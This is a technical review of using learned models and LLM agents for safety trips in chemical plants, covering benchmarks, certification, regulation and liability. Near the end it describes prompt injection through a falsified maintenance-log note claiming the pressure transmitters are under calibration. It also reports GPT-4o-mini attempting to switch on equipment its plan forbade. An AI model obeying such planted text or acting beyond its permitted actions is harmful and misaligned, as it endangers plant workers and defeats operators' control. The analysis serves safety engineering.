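Most published tests use the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulation that Downs and Vogel based on a real Eastman Chemical plant and published in 1993. The simulated plant has a reactor, condenser, separator, compressor and stripper. The usual dataset records 52 variables every three minutes and includes 20 or 21 faults, such as a sudden change in cooling water temperature, a sticking valve or a slow change in the reaction. Each test run lasts 48 hours, and the fault begins eight hours in.

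The control system compensates for many of the faults in this benchmark without the plant approaching a trip, so these faults place no demand on the safety function. A detection rate is therefore only indirect evidence about the average probability of failure on demand (PFDavg).

*Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring* (2026) compares eight detectors. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its inputs and then tries to reconstruct them. Developers train it only on normal data, so every fault is new to it, and it raises an alarm when the reconstruction is poor. The paper's own design also uses a map of known causes in the plant to learn which variables affect which others. It has the best balance of errors, missing about 18% of fault samples and raising false alarms on 5.9% of normal ones. The detector with the fewest false alarms, at 1.2%, misses 30% of fault samples.

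At one sample every three minutes, a false alarm rate of 5.9% means about 28 false alarms a day. The detector's two alarm limits were each set at a 1% significance level, so one might expect a rate of at most about 2%. The actual rate was roughly three times that, within the same simulator.

*Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation* (2025) tests unfamiliar faults more directly, by training classifiers on normal operation and 12 faults and then presenting three faults left out of training. On average, six existing methods assigned more than half of the unfamiliar samples to a state from the training data. The paper's new method did so for only 1.28%, by measuring how far each sample lay from the training examples in each operating mode.

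| Detector | Fault samples missed | False alarms | Faults used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring*, best balance | 17.8% | 5.9% | None |
| *Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring*, fewest false alarms | 30.0% | 1.2% | None |
| *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation*, new method | 1.28% of unfamiliar samples taken for a known state | 1.12% of known samples taken for an unknown fault | 12 |

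The bottom row measures something slightly different, because a "known state" can be another fault, and a model that classified a new fault as a familiar one might still trip. But three unfamiliar faults are a very small sample. Even if they were a random selection of everything that might go wrong, catching all three would give 95% confidence only that the model misses fewer than 63% of new kinds of fault.

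Results also vary greatly between designs. Fault 4 is a sudden change in the temperature of the reactor's cooling water, probably the benchmark's closest match to the cooling failure in the reactor example. The eight detectors in the 2026 comparison caught between 24% and 99.9% of its samples. *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* (Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues, 2026) reports that another network scored 0.515 on this fault and averaged 0.77 over 20 faults, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of faulty from normal data. The network subtracts each sensor's recent average before looking for patterns, which may hide a change that happens once and then persists.

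The best detector in a separate comparison of five methods was much simpler. It was a set of linear regressions that predict each sensor from all the others (Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues, 2026, *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis*). It scored 99.7% accuracy on fault 4. The abstract gives its range as 80% to 100%, but the detailed results include five faults with scores between 65% and 70%. The comparison also leaves out faults 3, 9 and 15, which researchers widely regard as undetectable. Leaving them out raises the average, though it may be fair, since a fault that hardly affects any reading may not be dangerous.

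These papers report detection rates, not delays, but a rate can still give a maximum delay. The best detector in the graph autoencoder study missed one of about 800 samples for fault 4, so its first alarm came within about six minutes. For the slow change in the reaction, the maximum delay is about an hour and three-quarters. On the example reactor, pressure rising at 10 kPa per second would go from normal to the vessel's design limit in one minute, before the second sample arrived. Diagnosis can take much longer than detection. *LaplaceDiag* (2026), a method for identifying which valve or other actuator has failed, uses 19.2 hours of data for each estimate.

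### Learned rules for ethylene oxidation

The ethylene oxidation study covers a timescale closer to that of a trip. Ethylene gives off heat when it reacts with oxygen, so a loss of cooling can cause a runaway. The researchers ran each failure 125 times in a commercial simulator and recorded the process from 2 to 100 seconds after the failure began. Their program then learned short logical rules for telling failures apart.

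The rules scored 0.92 on the same 0.5-to-1 scale for six failures that no single sensor reveals directly, using readings from six seconds after the failure. The best conventional method scored 0.89 and a neural network 0.83. In a separate set of runs, the score rose from 0.81 at two seconds to 0.98 at 20 seconds. It fell to 0.88 with ten failures instead of six, and to 0.75 for the hardest failure. The paper's results can't be converted into a PFDavg because it gives no rate of missed failures at a fixed alarm setting and doesn't test failures that were absent from training.

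The main advantage of the rules is that engineers can criticise them. One rule diagnoses a leak before the compressor when the measured flow stays the same and the temperature entering the heat exchanger rises. An engineer can check whether that makes physical sense. Another diagnoses a cooling water valve stuck shut when a temperature is between 165 and 166°C. A process engineer would immediately ask what happens at 170°C, but the same mistake in a neural network could go unnoticed.

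Ammar Khodja and colleagues checked whether their graph network's internal weights matched the plant's real connections. None of the ten strongest links matched, compared with four of ten for ordinary correlation. So a network's apparent explanation of its decision may be a poor basis for trusting it.

### What formal verification proves

Testing checks only selected inputs, while formal verification can cover every input within stated limits. Verification is practical for small networks because many use units that add up their weighted inputs and output the sum or zero, whichever is larger. Once the set of units that output zero is fixed, the whole network is a linear formula, and a verifier can calculate its highest and lowest values exactly.

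For example, let x be the reactor's pressure above 2,700 kPa, in hundreds of kPa, and let y be the fraction of coolant flow lost. An illustrative network has two units and trips when its score reaches 2:

- a = max(0, x − 1)
- b = max(0, y − 0.8)
- score = a − 0.5b

The team wants to prove that the network always trips at 3,000 kPa or above, which means x ≥ 3. In that range a is at least 2 and b is between 0 and 0.2, so the score could be as low as 1.9. The verifier then searches for an input that produces this score and finds one at x = 3 and y = 1. When the coolant has stopped completely, the network doesn't trip until 3,010 kPa. Ordinary tests might easily miss a gap of 10 kPa.

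The 20-unit network described earlier, under technology classes, has about a million combinations of active and inactive units. A verifier can rule out most of them in groups. A successful verification is stronger than any number of tests, because it covers every reading within the stated ranges.

However, the proof shows only that the network has the property engineers specified. They can specify that it must trip above 3,000 kPa, but a simple threshold already does that. The reason for using a network is to recognise a runaway that nobody can define as a set of limits, and without a definition, engineers cannot verify that the network will recognise it. IRT Saint Exupéry's *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) accordingly lists "specifiability" and "verifiability" as separate challenges. Verification could still set useful outer limits, for instance by proving that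 the network never trips while every reading is within its normal range.

A proof about how the network responds to readings does not establish that it responds correctly to the real pressure. If a transmitter sticks at 2,700 kPa, for example, the network receives an ordinary value even as the pressure rises. Engineers can require a stronger property, such as tripping correctly even if any one reading takes an arbitrary value. They also have to show that the program running in the plant performs the same arithmetic as the network they verified.

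### Drift, unfamiliar inputs and shared sensors

Even a sound test applies only to the plant as it was at the time. Catalysts age, heat exchangers get dirty and instruments drift, so a pattern that once indicated danger may become normal, or the reverse. Staff can monitor for these changes once the model is running, but the original reliability claim must include the conditions under which it holds.

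Training a detector on more kinds of operation does not always make it more reliable. Islam and Carden (2026), in *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems*, trained one autoencoder on three product grades together and a separate one for each grade. They then switched the simulated plant to another grade without updating the detector. For one such switch, the combined model detected the change in only two of nine runs, because it had learned to accept both grades as normal. The separate models detected every change. A plant using separate models would need a reliable way to signal the current grade to the safety system, and an operator who selected the wrong grade could cause a false trip.

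Shared sensors limit what a model can add to an existing trip. Common causes account for about 0.0004 of the pressure transmitters' PFDavg of 0.0007, and the same failures would corrupt the inputs of a model that reads only those transmitters, so even a perfect model could remove only the other 0.0003. Temperature and coolant flow sensors would give it independent information, as long as they don't share a power supply, a calibration mistake or a data link with the pressure transmitters.

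### Obstacles in IEC 61508 and proposed remedies

*Locks for the use of IEC 61508 to ML Safety-Critical Applications*, from the French institute for industrial risks (INERIS), examines why the existing standard handles these problems poorly. It concludes that the standard's framework for certifying a SIL does not suit algorithms as complex as machine learning can be. The paper proposes a new safety life cycle, a minimum level of transparency and explainability, and a demonstration of robustness that combines formal verification, testing and new metrics.

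*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) identifies the steps where the usual process fails. Like TR 5469, it describes incomplete specifications and retesting after retraining, and it adds that developers can't trace a wrong output to a particular part of the model. These difficulties support the INERIS call for a different life cycle, since more testing at the end would solve only some of them.

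Better explanations would help with the review, but Morikawa and Matsubara assessed four explanation techniques and rated none fully capable of supporting specification, consistency checks, internal testing or quality management. Combining several techniques might cover part of this work.

Their other proposals include measuring the dangerous failure rate directly and using evidence from service, but the shortage of demands limits both. They also suggest an independent monitor that can override the model. This is a sound approach, but it moves the safety claim from the model to the monitor. The monitor must then meet the SIL originally assigned to the model, and the model no longer counts as safety-related.

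Redundant models are another option. Morikawa and Matsubara call for at least three, with different inputs or with different designs, training data and development teams. Suppose each of three models misses one demand in ten, and any one of them can trip the plant. If their errors were independent, all three would miss only one demand in 1,000. But if a tenth of each model's misses were on demands too difficult for any of them, all three would miss at least one demand in 100.

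*Can we reconcile safety objectives with machine learning performances?* finds that models in its railway and automotive examples are far from their safety targets. One remedy it considers is letting a model decline to classify unfamiliar inputs. When a learned trip declines, the plant must either trip, which turns possible missed trips into false ones, or keep running, in which case a conventional trip has to provide the protection.

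*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from the UK's Institution of Engineering and Technology, says that alternative safety arguments will have to fill the gap between AI methods and conventional good practice. It organises these arguments under ten "pillars", from data to maintenance. This is sensible, but a plant that wants to claim a SIL still needs a credible figure for missed demands.

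### Which SIL claims could the evidence carry?

The published results do not support a SIL 2 claim for a neural network that makes the trip decision. The benchmark studies measure performance on samples rather than demands, mostly in one simulator, and their best general detector misses about 18% of fault samples. They give even less support for letting a network veto a trip. To keep the reactor within its target, the team would need evidence from over 4,000 representative demands that the model almost never blocks a real trip.

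SIL 1 is conceivable for a narrow function. A team might provoke 29 or more varied runaways in a well-instrumented test reactor and use them to check a simulator that covers many more. The hazard would need to have only a few causes, all well understood, and the model would have to stay frozen. The team would also have to meet the standard's requirements for systematic failures, which a successful test does not replace. Claiming a risk reduction factor of 10 for a model outside the SIS is more modest, but it needs the same 29 demands because it also means a PFDavg of 0.1.

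The reliability of a linear soft sensor is easier to demonstrate, because engineers can check its whole formula and don't have to rely on demand counts alone. It could plausibly support SIL 2 in a process that is close to linear, if the instruments that supply its inputs are good enough.

For most neural networks today, a plant can realistically claim no risk reduction. It could still give such a model trip-only authority over a reactor that is already safe enough without it and can stop safely at any time. The plant would then mainly have to show that the model cannot interfere with the conventional trip and rarely causes false trips. Ten similar reactors could provide the three plant-years of evidence needed for a limit of one false trip a year in about four months, though that period may include too few start-ups to be convincing.

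## Has a learned safety function been certified, and which laws would apply?

FM Approvals, an American certification body, has certified at least two safety sensors that use neural networks to SIL 3 under IEC 61508. One detects flames and the other detects the sound of leaking gas. There seems to be no public example of a certified learned model that assesses the state of a process and initiates a trip. Even if such a model were certified, the plant's owner would have to justify the rest of the safety function.

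### What a certificate covers

Certifiers mostly approve parts rather than whole safety functions. The *Annex to the Partial Accreditation Certificate D-ZE-11190-01-02* (2024), from Germany's national accreditation body, DAkkS, describes one certifier's field as functional safety for "components (objects, devices and systems)". A certificate for a pressure transmitter therefore covers the transmitter but not the reactor's high-pressure trip.

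The certification company exida has assessed a Rosemount pressure transmitter of the kind the reactor might use. The transmitter's hardware meets the fault tolerance rules for SIL 2 on its own and for SIL 3 with redundancy. In a report on a level switch, exida says a user can put the device's failure rates into a model of the whole SIF to determine "in part" whether it is suitable. The owner also has to justify the set point, the voting, the response time, the valve and the proof tests.

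A very good sensor barely improves a safety function that uses ordinary valves. The flame detector described below is certified for SIL 3 and has a published PFDavg of 0.000017. Combining it with the pair of shutdown valves in the 61508 Association's example, which has a PFDavg of 0.0027, would give only a SIL 2 function.

A learned component means more work for the owner. Myklebust and colleagues add phases to the IEC 61511 life cycle for a SIF that contains AI, including analysing the hazards the AI introduces, preparing data, training, monitoring for drift and deciding when to retrain. They note that existing functional safety standards do not cover these phases. They suggest a safety case, in which the team uses evidence to argue that the system is safe.

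Certificates also depend on the software version. Emerson tells users of a conventional gas detector how to check its firmware version, and has a modification process to keep later changes from affecting the certification. The supplier of a learned model would need a similar process that covers retraining.

### Two neural networks certified at SIL 3

The flame detector is the FL4000H, made by General Monitors, now part of the safety equipment company MSA. A diagram from MSA (2024) shows readings from four infrared sensors passing through conventional pre-processing, a neural network that classifies them, and conventional post-processing before they reach the outputs. The network has to distinguish fire from lightning, reflected sunlight, arc welding and hot objects. The detector then sends an alarm signal, and separate equipment determines what to shut down.

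The logic solver and valves can stay conventional while a learned network in the detector determines whether there is a fire. The network can both raise an alarm and withhold one. If a plant relies on this detector alone and the network classifies a fire as sunlight, the trip logic never receives a demand.

General Monitors' *Safety Manual FL4000H and FL4000 Multi-Spectral Infrared Flame Detectors* (2009) gives enough data to check where the PFDavg comes from. Undetected dangerous failures occur at 6.45 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, and the plant tests the detector every 90 days (2,160 hours). Dangerous failures that the diagnostics catch occur at 2.55 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and put the detector out of action for a four-hour repair:

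PFDavg ≈ (6.45 × 10⁻⁹ × 2,160) / 2 + 2.55 × 10⁻⁶ × 4 ≈ 0.000017

This matches the published figure, which excludes cases where the hardware is working but the network fails to recognise a fire. If the network missed one real fire in 1,000, the true PFDavg would be about 0.001, or 60 times the published figure, and the detector would drop to the SIL 2 band. The published PFDavg would be the same even if the network were this bad, though there is no reason to think it is.

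The certificate covers more than hardware, because FM Approvals assessed the detector against Parts 1, 2 and 3 of IEC 61508, and Part 3 covers software. Process Worldwide's *Flame Detection for the Oil Industry* reports that the Building Research Establishment also certified the detector to EN 54-10, the European standard for flame detectors. That standard includes test fires, which give more direct evidence about the network than a failure rate calculation does.

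The second device, the Observer-i, picks up the ultrasound that gas makes as it escapes under pressure. According to General Monitors (2024), its developers trained the network on recordings of gas leaks and industrial background noise, and the device is FM certified to IEC 61508 at SIL 3. At the default setting, it can detect a methane leak of 0.1 kg per second from 17 metres away.

The Observer-i can also use a conventional alarm threshold. According to Gassonic's manual, the user sets this sound level in Classic Mode, while the network's output determines the alarm in Enhanced Mode. The two modes do not run as independent channels, so the threshold does not back up the network. The manufacturer lists the certificate without limiting it to either mode, so a buyer should ask FM Approvals which one the assessment covered.

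A plant can also switch modes easily, by writing a 0 or a 1 to a register over the detector's data link, according to the register list in MSA's *Gassonic Observer-i* (2016). It can change the alarm delay the same way, up to 240 seconds. An owner who validated one mode would have to control access to that link as carefully as access to the trip program.

These certificates weaken the claim that IEC 61508 bans neural networks above SIL 1. The disputed row on artificial intelligence was already in the 1998 edition, which still applied when the flame detector's manual came out in November 2009. The 2010 edition kept the row, and MSA still advertised the certificate in 2024. The assessors may have read the standard narrowly or accepted a special justification, but the product documents don't give their reasoning.

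This precedent is hard to apply to the reactor. A test team can light hundreds of fires or release gas hundreds of times, and what counts as a fire hardly changes from plant to plant. A model that predicts runaways has to learn how a particular reactor behaves, and a test team can't safely cause 299 real runaways.

### Certificates and services in other industries

Certificates from other industries are mostly even less relevant to a learned trip:

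- **Road vehicles, hardware:** TÜV Nord certified aiMotive's aiWare4, a processor design for running neural networks, to ASIL B, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. ASIL is the car industry's scale, running from A to D. The certificate covers the processor design and not the decisions of any network that runs on it.
- **Road vehicles, management:** TÜV Rheinland (2026) issued its first certificate under ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI safety in vehicles, in August. It covers the management processes of the research centre of the Chinese carmaker Dongfeng, not a learned component.
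- **Machinery:** LUIS sells a deep-learning camera that detects objects in configurable warning zones. It has a certificate under GS-Bau-70, a German test scheme for construction machinery, which is not a SIL. The camera sends warning signals, and whether a conventional safety circuit stops the machine depends on the installation.
- **Rail:** safe.trAIn (2025), a German research project on driverless regional trains, assumes that only machine learning can detect obstacles on the track. It found no railway safety standard for AI-based perception, so it is evidence of a gap and not a precedent.

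The German research institute Fraunhofer IKS reports a similar gap in machinery standards, which it says give no explicit method for using machine learning in safety-critical applications.

Certifiers already sell services in this area. The company exida offers design reviews, statistical analysis and certification, and includes the process industry among its fields (*Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence Services*). But it is still developing a strategy to certify "some ML models in some applications", and its accreditation does not yet cover the scheme. In its slides, exida (2025) acknowledges that engineers need new techniques to analyse a model's behaviour and to show that its training data cover the conditions it will meet.

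The German TÜV organisations will begin regularly operating a joint AI certification programme in 2027, according to TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*. Its pilot partners were a software company, the Baden-Württemberg police and a care advice service. TÜV AUSTRIA advertises another independent certificate, TRUSTIFAI, in *Vertrauenswürdige KI*. A plant might use such certificates as evidence of good development practice, but they do not replace a SIL assessment.

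### Great Britain: existing law and 247 uses

No British law specifically forbids a learned trip. HSE holds that the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 already covers AI, because the Act sets goals and does not prescribe the technology for meeting them. An employer has to assess the risks of any AI that affects health and safety, including cyber security threats, and reduce them "so far as is reasonably practicable".

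That test could eventually favour learned trips. If a trip-only model reliably prevented serious accidents at a modest cost, an inspector might ask why a plant had not installed one. A veto is much harder to defend, because leaving it out is the reasonably practicable way to avoid its risks.

A large refinery also comes under the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH). Its operator must take all measures necessary to prevent major accidents and describe them in a safety report, which the COMAH Competent Authority examines. The authority does not certify individual trips, but it can challenge the report and prohibit operation if the safety measures are seriously deficient. HSE inspectors can also issue a prohibition notice where an activity risks serious injury.

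The owner would have to convince inspectors who have little specific guidance to work from. HSE's plans for 2026/27 include publishing guidance on how health and safety law applies to AI. The version of its position dated 31 December 2025 did not include this commitment. HSE has also examined AI in process safety with support from the UK's AI Security Institute.

In *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors*, HSE researchers Chambers, Anderson and colleagues (2025) collected descriptions of 247 uses of AI from HSE staff and an anonymous survey. They sorted the descriptions with a language-processing model that was about 84% accurate on a sample of 100.

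| Use | Share of the 247 |
|---|---|
| Health and safety management, such as drafting risk assessments | 25.9% |
| Control of plant or equipment | 21.0% |
| Occupational monitoring | 16.2% |
| Maintenance | 3.6% |
| Other | 33.2% |

The 21% is about 52 uses, but the category also includes autonomous vehicles, robots, drones and warehouse forklifts. Construction, logistics and manufacturing were the most strongly represented sectors, so process control is probably only a small part of it. In one process example, models dynamically set fill level limits and monitor for overpressure. If such a limit triggers a trip, the model partly controls whether the trip happens.

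Respondents mentioned human approval of safety-critical outputs, separate safety systems without AI, testing before use, continuous monitoring and automatic shutdown when the AI fails. Some named TR 5469. Others relied on third-party reviews, although the third party was sometimes another department of the same company. The measures are sensible, but Chambers and colleagues only list the assurance that respondents reported and do not show that any of it worked.

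The survey can't establish how common any of this is, because the respondents chose to take part, many through LinkedIn, and described their own systems. Their knowledge also varied. For computer vision, 23.5% of the answers about the underlying technology were "don't know". The researchers suggest this may be because people buy complete camera systems without realising they contain a neural network. The same could easily happen with a flame detector, so a plant might have had a neural network in a safety function for years without anyone there thinking of it as AI.

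### United States: good engineering practice

The main American rule is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) process safety management standard, 29 CFR 1910.119. It covers processes that hold more than set quantities of dangerous chemicals, so it applies to most refineries and many chemical plants. It doesn't mention machine learning.

Under this rule, the employer must document that its equipment complies with "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices" (RAGAGEP). The employer can choose which practice to follow but must be able to defend the choice. OSHA has accepted the American version of IEC 61511, published by the International Society of Automation, as one such practice for safety instrumented systems.

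A learned trip would therefore face the same obstacle as elsewhere. An employer who follows the American version of IEC 61511 must meet the standards' software requirements. Any alternative would have to be another recognised practice, and none is established for neural networks in trips. A technical report such as TR 5469 may not qualify, because it sets no requirements.

Three other duties in the OSHA rule would affect a learned model:

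- The process hazard analysis, which the employer must update at least every five years, has to cover the failure of engineering controls. For a learned trip, that would include missed and false trips.
- The mechanical integrity rules require inspection and testing of emergency shutdown systems, sensors, alarms and interlocks.
- Management of change applies to everything except a "replacement in kind". A retrained network would hardly count as one, since its purpose is to behave differently from the old network.

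OSHA does not normally approve a trip before a plant uses it, but its inspectors can cite the employer later, often after an accident. The Environmental Protection Agency has a parallel rule to protect people outside the plant. An owner could therefore install a learned trip without a federal regulator's permission and find out several years later that the regulator considers it unacceptable.

### European Union: three overlapping laws

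The **Seveso III Directive** (2012/18/EU) covers sites with large quantities of dangerous substances. Like COMAH, which grew out of it, it requires the operator to take all necessary measures and prove to the national authority that it has done so. Operators of the most hazardous sites must show in a safety report that their equipment is adequately safe and reliable. If a change could significantly affect the risk of a major accident, they must review the report and inform the authority before making it. Replacing the reactor's trip logic with a neural network would probably count as such a change. The authority must prohibit operation if the preventive measures are seriously deficient.

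The EU Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027. It lists safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" among the products that a notified body must assess before sale. A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has designated for this work. Manufacturers of most other machinery can assess their own products.

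A compressor is machinery, but a reactor with its pipes and vessels generally is not, so the regulation does not cover many process trips. It is also unclear whether a network frozen before sale still has "self-evolving behaviour". If only models that learn in service have it, notified bodies would be assessing the kind of component that TR 5469 excludes from safety functions.

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. A learned trip fits that definition. An AI system that is a safety component is "high-risk", the category with the heaviest duties, only if it also qualifies by one of two routes.

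The first route covers safety components of products that need a third-party assessment under certain EU product laws, including those on machinery, pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres. The second route covers safety components that help to run road traffic, critical digital infrastructure or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Oil refining and chemical manufacture are not on that list. The following classifications are an interpretation of the Act as adopted in 2024.

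| Learned safety component | Relevant route | Probably high-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Trip on a chemical reactor, built by the plant for its own use | None | No |
| Trip at a refinery that makes petrol | None | No |
| Instrumented protection sold as a substitute for a vessel's relief valve | Pressure equipment | Yes |
| Self-evolving component that stops a compressor | Machinery | Yes |
| Shutdown at a terminal that feeds the public gas network | Gas supply | Yes |

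So the answer for a refinery or chemical plant is usually no, but a site could contain exceptions, as might be the case at a chemical works that supplies heat to nearby homes. The third row matters for vessels that have no relief valve, because the instrumented system is then the device that keeps the pressure within the permitted limit.

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the infrastructure route and from 2 August 2027 for the product route. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. A plant should check the amended text before relying on either pair of dates.

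High-risk status would require risk management, suitable training data, technical documentation, event logs and human oversight. The provider has most of these duties. A plant that develops its own model and puts it into service is both the provider and the user, and a plant that substantially modifies a purchased model can take over the provider's duties.

Meeting IEC 61508 would not automatically satisfy the Act, because EU law presumes conformity only for products that follow harmonised standards, whose references the EU publishes in its Official Journal. Sovrano and Masetti noted in 2022 that IEC 61508 was not one of these. They predicted that the EU would harmonise or replace it by 2024, which was too optimistic. Myklebust and colleagues outline a slower process, in which TR 5469 leads to TS 22440 and then to a European standard that the EU could harmonise.

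### Who answers for a failure

If the reactor's learned trip missed a runaway reaction and the explosion killed two people, the authorities in all three jurisdictions would start with the company that runs the plant. The company would still have its duties under safety law even if it had bought a certified device or followed a supplier's advice. In Britain, an employer charged under the 1974 Act has to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. A certificate would help with that defence only if the plant had used the device within its certified conditions.

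The supplier can also be liable. British law requires companies that design or supply equipment for use at work to make it safe so far as is reasonably practicable. After Buncefield, the court fined the manufacturer and the installer of the faulty switch, though lightly. A court might treat the supplier of a learned model more severely if the supplier had concealed known errors.

Contracts usually shift the cost back towards the plant. MSA's warranty for the Observer-i limits the company's obligation to the cost of the equipment, disclaims consequential damages and makes the customer liable for misuse. Such terms settle who pays between buyer and seller, but they do not generally prevent an injured worker or neighbour, who never signed the contract, from suing either company.

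Claims against software suppliers are about to become easier in the EU. The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that one is likely. The directive does not cover the plant's own lost production or damage to property used only for business.

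Retraining could shift responsibility again. Under the directive, a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and puts it into service can count as the manufacturer. A plant that retrains a purchased model on its own data might therefore be responsible as both operator and manufacturer. The contract should specify who may retrain the model, who validates each version and who keeps the records.

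Giving a model veto authority would leave the owner in the weakest legal position. If a conventional trip fails because a valve sticks, the owner can point to how it tested and maintained the valve. But if a model blocks the trip, the logs will show that the transmitters detected the danger, the logic sent a shutdown command, and the model, which the owner chose to install, kept the feed valve open.

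## Could a language-model agent make shutdown decisions?

A language-model agent is a large language model (LLM) with software that lets it read data and issue commands. On the reactor, an agent could read the alarms, the pressure trend, the operating procedures and the shift log, then close the feed valve. Current agents are unsuitable for making the trip decision, mainly because nobody can guarantee how quickly they will answer or that they will answer the same way twice. They look more useful for problems that develop over hours, and for helping engineers write conventional trip logic.

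### What nine cyber security agencies advise

The most direct official advice is that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments". Operational technology (OT) means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The advice comes from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published in December 2025 with eight other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies define safety as functional safety, so the advice covers trips.

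The agencies' main reason is that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical industrial decisions independently. An LLM can hallucinate, producing plausible but false information that could mislead operators. The agencies also warn that automated decisions may change over time and that failures may spread if AI links actions more tightly. They present these points as judgements, without supporting test results.

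The agencies' advice on active control is less absolute. They say owners should limit AI's control of equipment without a "human in the loop", a person who can intervene, because of safety concerns and delays. Problems can escalate before operators notice them. Any process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. The agencies also prefer designs that send data out of the control network without giving the AI system a permanent connection back in. An agent that only advises can work this way, but one that closes a valve needs some inbound connection.

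The guidance is voluntary and does not override existing law, so a plant could lawfully ignore it. After an accident, though, an inspector might well ask why the plant had ignored it.

### A time budget for the reactor

The reactor's pressure takes 30 seconds to rise from the trip limit to the vessel's design limit, and the specification allows 15 of those seconds for closing the valve. The valve takes nearly all of that time to move, and the transmitters and logic solver need perhaps one second. An agent placed between the logic solver and the valve would therefore have at most the remaining 15 seconds to decide.

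In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) timed agents' responses to faults in a simulated chemical plant. The table adds the average times for GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, to the reactor's 15 seconds.

| What makes the decision | Average decision time | Valve closed after | Within 30 seconds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure threshold | Included in the 15 seconds | 15 seconds | Yes |
| Agent alone | 8 seconds | 23 seconds | Yes |
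| Agent, reviewed by a second call to the same model | 20 seconds | 35 seconds | No |
| Agent, checked against fixed rules | 28 seconds | 43 seconds | No |
| Agent, checked by simulating the next 30 minutes | 118 seconds | 133 seconds | No |

Only the agent with no check on its decisions is fast enough, and the slowest combination of model and check in the study averaged 405 seconds. These delays did not affect the study's results, because the simulation was paused while the agents worked. A person could not realistically approve each decision within 15 seconds either, so the agencies' main safeguard would not help with a trip this fast.

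A trip decision is simpler than planning a recovery, so a purpose-built agent could be quicker. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) reports that single calls to two other small models took two to three seconds. The paper still rules out using its agents where the process imposes hard real-time limits.

The agent's slowest answers matter more than its average response time, because a late answer counts as a miss and the reactor's target allows the agent to miss only about one demand in 1,400. If the agent ran on a cloud service that was unreachable 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year, the outages alone would exceed that allowance. Engineers could wire the valve to close when no answer arrives, but each outage would then cause a spurious trip.

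Starting the agent earlier, at the 2,850 kPa alarm, would give it 30 seconds to decide, barely enough for the version with rule checks. But something has to start the agent. The reactor goes from normal pressure to its design limit in one minute, and the statistical monitor that Vyas and Mercangöz used took between one and 8.5 minutes to confirm a fault in four diagnostic tests.

### The same readings, a different answer

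Unlike a threshold, an LLM can give different answers to the same readings, because developers usually build in some randomness, as CISA and its partners note. Vyas, Gill and colleagues ran each simulated fault ten times. GPT-4o-mini recovered from a stuck cooling valve in four of the ten runs. In a different plant, it recovered from a worn pump in five of ten.

This makes a proof test much less informative. Suppose that for one set of dangerous readings, an agent fails to order a trip 1 time in 100. It would still have a 90% chance of passing ten yearly tests in a row. Asking the agent three times and taking a 2oo3 vote would cut the failure rate to about 1 in 3,000 if the errors were purely random. Voting would not help if the agent had misunderstood the situation, because all three answers would probably share the mistake.

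Developers can turn off the deliberate randomness, but the model's answer may still depend on how the software presents the data. In one of Alhazmi's scenarios on the Tennessee Eastman process, the product was 13.6 percentage points away from its target composition. The summary given to Claude Sonnet-5 showed the target and the measurement as separate numbers, and the model did not correct the error in any of three runs. Alhazmi then added the difference between the two numbers to the summary, and the model corrected the error in all three.

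A cloud supplier may also alter a model without notice, as Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*. They recommend fixing the model version, recording it with every decision, and replaying recorded faults after each update. These precautions are sensible for a model that only gives advice. If the model could trip the reactor, each update would be a modification under IEC 61511, and a few dozen recorded faults would be far short of the 4,000 demands needed to support the reactor's target. Running the model on the plant's own computers would at least let the owner decide when it changes.

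### Inputs that can contain instructions

The reactor's trip logic reads three pressures. Someone could falsify a pressure signal, but the logic would treat it only as a number. An agent may also read alarm descriptions, maintenance notes and procedures, and any of these could contain text that it follows as an instruction. This is called prompt injection. For example, an attacker who could edit the maintenance log might write that all three pressure transmitters are under calibration and their high readings are false.

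A note written in good faith could do the same damage if nobody deleted it after the calibration. Engineers can list every reading three transmitters might produce, but not every sentence that might appear in a log.

In their tutorial, Vyas and colleagues call prompt injection a credible threat once a model reads text from the plant. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for judging whether an agent's proposed industrial actions are admissible, cites tests of agents on untrusted data and concludes that an agent can complete a task and still behave unsafely.

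Agents may also exceed their instructions when no attacker is involved. In the simulations for *From Detection to Action*, GPT-4o-mini sometimes tried to switch on equipment that its plan did not allow. Telling an agent not to interfere with a trip is therefore much weaker protection than giving it no connection through which it could interfere.

### Tests on simulated plants

Three studies from 2026 give the best available evidence on how agents handle plant faults. In all three, conventional controllers kept running the plant underneath the agent.

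| Study | Task | Models | Result | Harmful or needless actions | Delay |
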